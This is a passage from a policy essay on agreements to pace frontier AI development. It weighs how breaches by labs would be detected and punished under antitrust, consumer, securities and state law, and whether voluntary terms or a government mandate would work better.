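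None of the main proposals of autumn 2026 includes a bond. A company could set one up fairly simply for a single release by paying money into an account that an evaluator unlocks once the test is complete. However, the agreement is no longer purely self-enforcing once an outside body can take the money, because labs that joined out of self-interest then comply partly to avoid being punished by someone else.

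### Who would detect a breach, and who would respond

Most of the current proposals give a partial answer to the question of detection and say much less about the response.

| Proposal | Who would detect a breach | How soon | Who would respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Nobody yet | Not applicable | Nobody yet |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators inside the company | Perhaps within days, but rivals wait for publication | Rivals, staff and customers, if they choose to |
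| White House Accord | An external auditor | At an audit | The company and its board |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic, and possibly its evaluators | Unclear | Nobody in particular |
| OpenAI's common limits | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| The law Amodei proposes | Evaluators, licensed testers and regulators | Possibly before release | A regulator, which could block the model |

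More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed the July statement. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They didn't call for a pause. Their reason was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, as the best-response test would suggest.

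The signatories don't agree on what the tools should be. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer the labs to design them voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google suspects that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic. The statement commits no company to anything, so none can breach it. It may still affect compliance indirectly, by showing executives how many of their staff would object to a reckless release.

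The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 goes further, with four layers of control that include an external auditor and a board committee, but it states no penalty. If an auditor reports only to the board, a company that breaks the agreement decides its own punishment, and rivals may never learn of the breach. The Accord would give companies more reason to comply if auditors had to publish serious findings by a fixed date.

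The law in Part 2 would cover risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, the wait before a new model may help build the next, and the overall pace. Diario TI reports that companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, not only when they launch it. Regulators could block releases, training runs and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A block takes away the gain from a breach, so the regulator doesn't have to guess how much an early release is worth, as it would when setting a fine.

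Amodei would let a qualified agency set the capability thresholds and proposes no specific numbers himself. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects contested judgment calls, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development.

### How the law already changes the payoffs

Antitrust law could punish labs for keeping an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. Courts automatically condemn a bare agreement to restrict output, and the firm doubts that any safety justification would save it. For other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. An agreement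 to fund safety research together while each lab sets its own timetable would be much easier to defend than an agreement to slow down.

The legal risk weakens an agreement even if nobody sues. Suppose it lowers each lab's payoff by 1 a quarter for as long as the agreement lasts. Mutual compliance is then worth 9 a quarter instead of 10, the future loss falls from 36 to 27, and the gap at release grows from 14 to 23. A written penalty for shipping early would help close that gap, but a prosecutor could also use it as good evidence.

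Amodei therefore wants the government to let competitors discuss limits. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver and notes that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of Amodei's plan within hours. Existing law protects some joint research, though Holland & Knight considers that protection only partial.

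Without a waiver, each lab can still slow down on its own. Antitrust law generally allows competitors to act alike if they haven't agreed to, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace their development without any agreement. Embedded evaluators suit this approach because each company can invite them in separately and let its rivals read what the evaluators publish.

Consumer law instead makes broken promises more expensive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. It could try to treat a broken safety promise the same way if customers relied on it. For a first offense, though, it often obtains only an order to stop, with fines if the company later violates the order. A company can also reduce its legal risk by wording its promises vaguely or changing its policy before departing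 from it.

California's SB 53 is more specific. It penalizes a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published framework, and only the state's attorney general can sue. If one unit in the two-lab example stands for $100 million, an early release gains the lab $5 billion, and the penalty needed to stop it is $1.4 billion. A $1 million fine would be far too small to deter the release, although publicity from a lawsuit might deter it.

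The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so its main commitments are not in the document with legal force. SB 53 helps a little with hidden breaches, because large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though rivals can't read these summaries.

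Securities law may provide a stronger check for companies with public shareholders. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed its pretraining delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The disclosure makes it more likely that the delay was real, but it wouldn't stop Anthropic from ending the delay early, because the prospectus described a decision without committing the company to stick to it.

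### When one lab's promises conflict

A lab may also be unable to keep all its promises at once. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (October 2026) concerns this problem for a lab that promises both to keep risk below a ceiling and to finish by a certain date.

In Gan's three-lab model, finishing in 30 months under a common rule leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. A lab that had promised both to finish within 30 months and to keep that chance below 10 percent would have to break one of its promises. It might not have known this when it made them, for example if it had expected safety research to go faster.

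If a lab has also promised customers or investors a release date, rivals have to guess which promise it will break. In the two-lab example, suppose that missing the deadline would cost the lab another 20 in penalties. The gain from shipping on time rises from 50 to 70, and the gap rises from 14 to 34. A bond that was large enough without the deadline penalty would now be too small. Labs could avoid this by writing into their commercial contracts that a failed or unfinished safety test extends the deadline without penalty.

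### Voluntary terms or a mandate

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has defended voluntary terms as flexible and capable of binding companies through reputation and consumer law. The case for flexibility is strong in this field. Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure but listed reasons it might mislead, and a legislature that had written it into law would find it hard to change, while a company can tighten its own rules quickly. A damaged reputation can also partly substitute for a fine, particularly when customers are businesses that won't give an unreliable model access to their systems.

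David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made a blunter version of the case on 13 September. In a post quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He argued that their companies set the pace of the frontier, that a damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous product liability, and that customers already punish unpredictable models. On this view, the gain from shipping a dangerous model is much smaller than 50 and may be negative.

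That seems right for faults that customers notice or courts can trace, and it fits OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. It is less convincing for a catastrophe that would cost more than a company is worth, because the company can't lose more than that. Sacks also told the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is to "agree not to build it", and in the same post mocked the idea that they need relief from antitrust law. But an explicit agreement between them is what would create the antitrust risk.

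Amodei doesn't rely on voluntary terms because they don't bind a company that refuses them. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in his September essay he wanted companies to start setting standards together while legislation was pending. By November he was arguing that self-regulation isn't enough, since a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. He compared the rules he wants with those for aircraft and medicines. He would also keep existing liability and let states go further than federal law.

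A mandate would help even the companies that would have complied anyway, because each could be more confident that its rivals would wait. But companies would then have to believe that the government would enforce it, even if that meant blocking a valuable product from a national champion, perhaps while a foreign competitor was catching up. The penalty will deter them less if they doubt this. An American mandate also doesn't bind Chinese developers. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, and would therefore require an international agreement.

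Sacks and other critics mainly object that mandates protect the companies that ask for them. He accused the two leaders of wanting friendly evaluators to police competitors who aren't at the frontier, and called the demand for a preferred framework a possible "bid for regulatory capture". The American Conservative adds that heavy requirements would crush new companies, since only rich incumbents could afford them. The economist George Stigler argued decades ago that industries tend to acquire their own regulation and shape it for their benefit.

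Amodei's answer is to apply the law only to frontier companies. That spares a small startup, but a growing company would still face the costs once it became a serious rival. How much a mandate protects incumbents depends on what it requires. Embedded evaluators, licensed tests and large bonds cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. A shared capability limit instead helps smaller companies catch up by holding the leaders in place. If the leaders support the expensive procedures and resist the limit, the critics' suspicion will look much more plausible.
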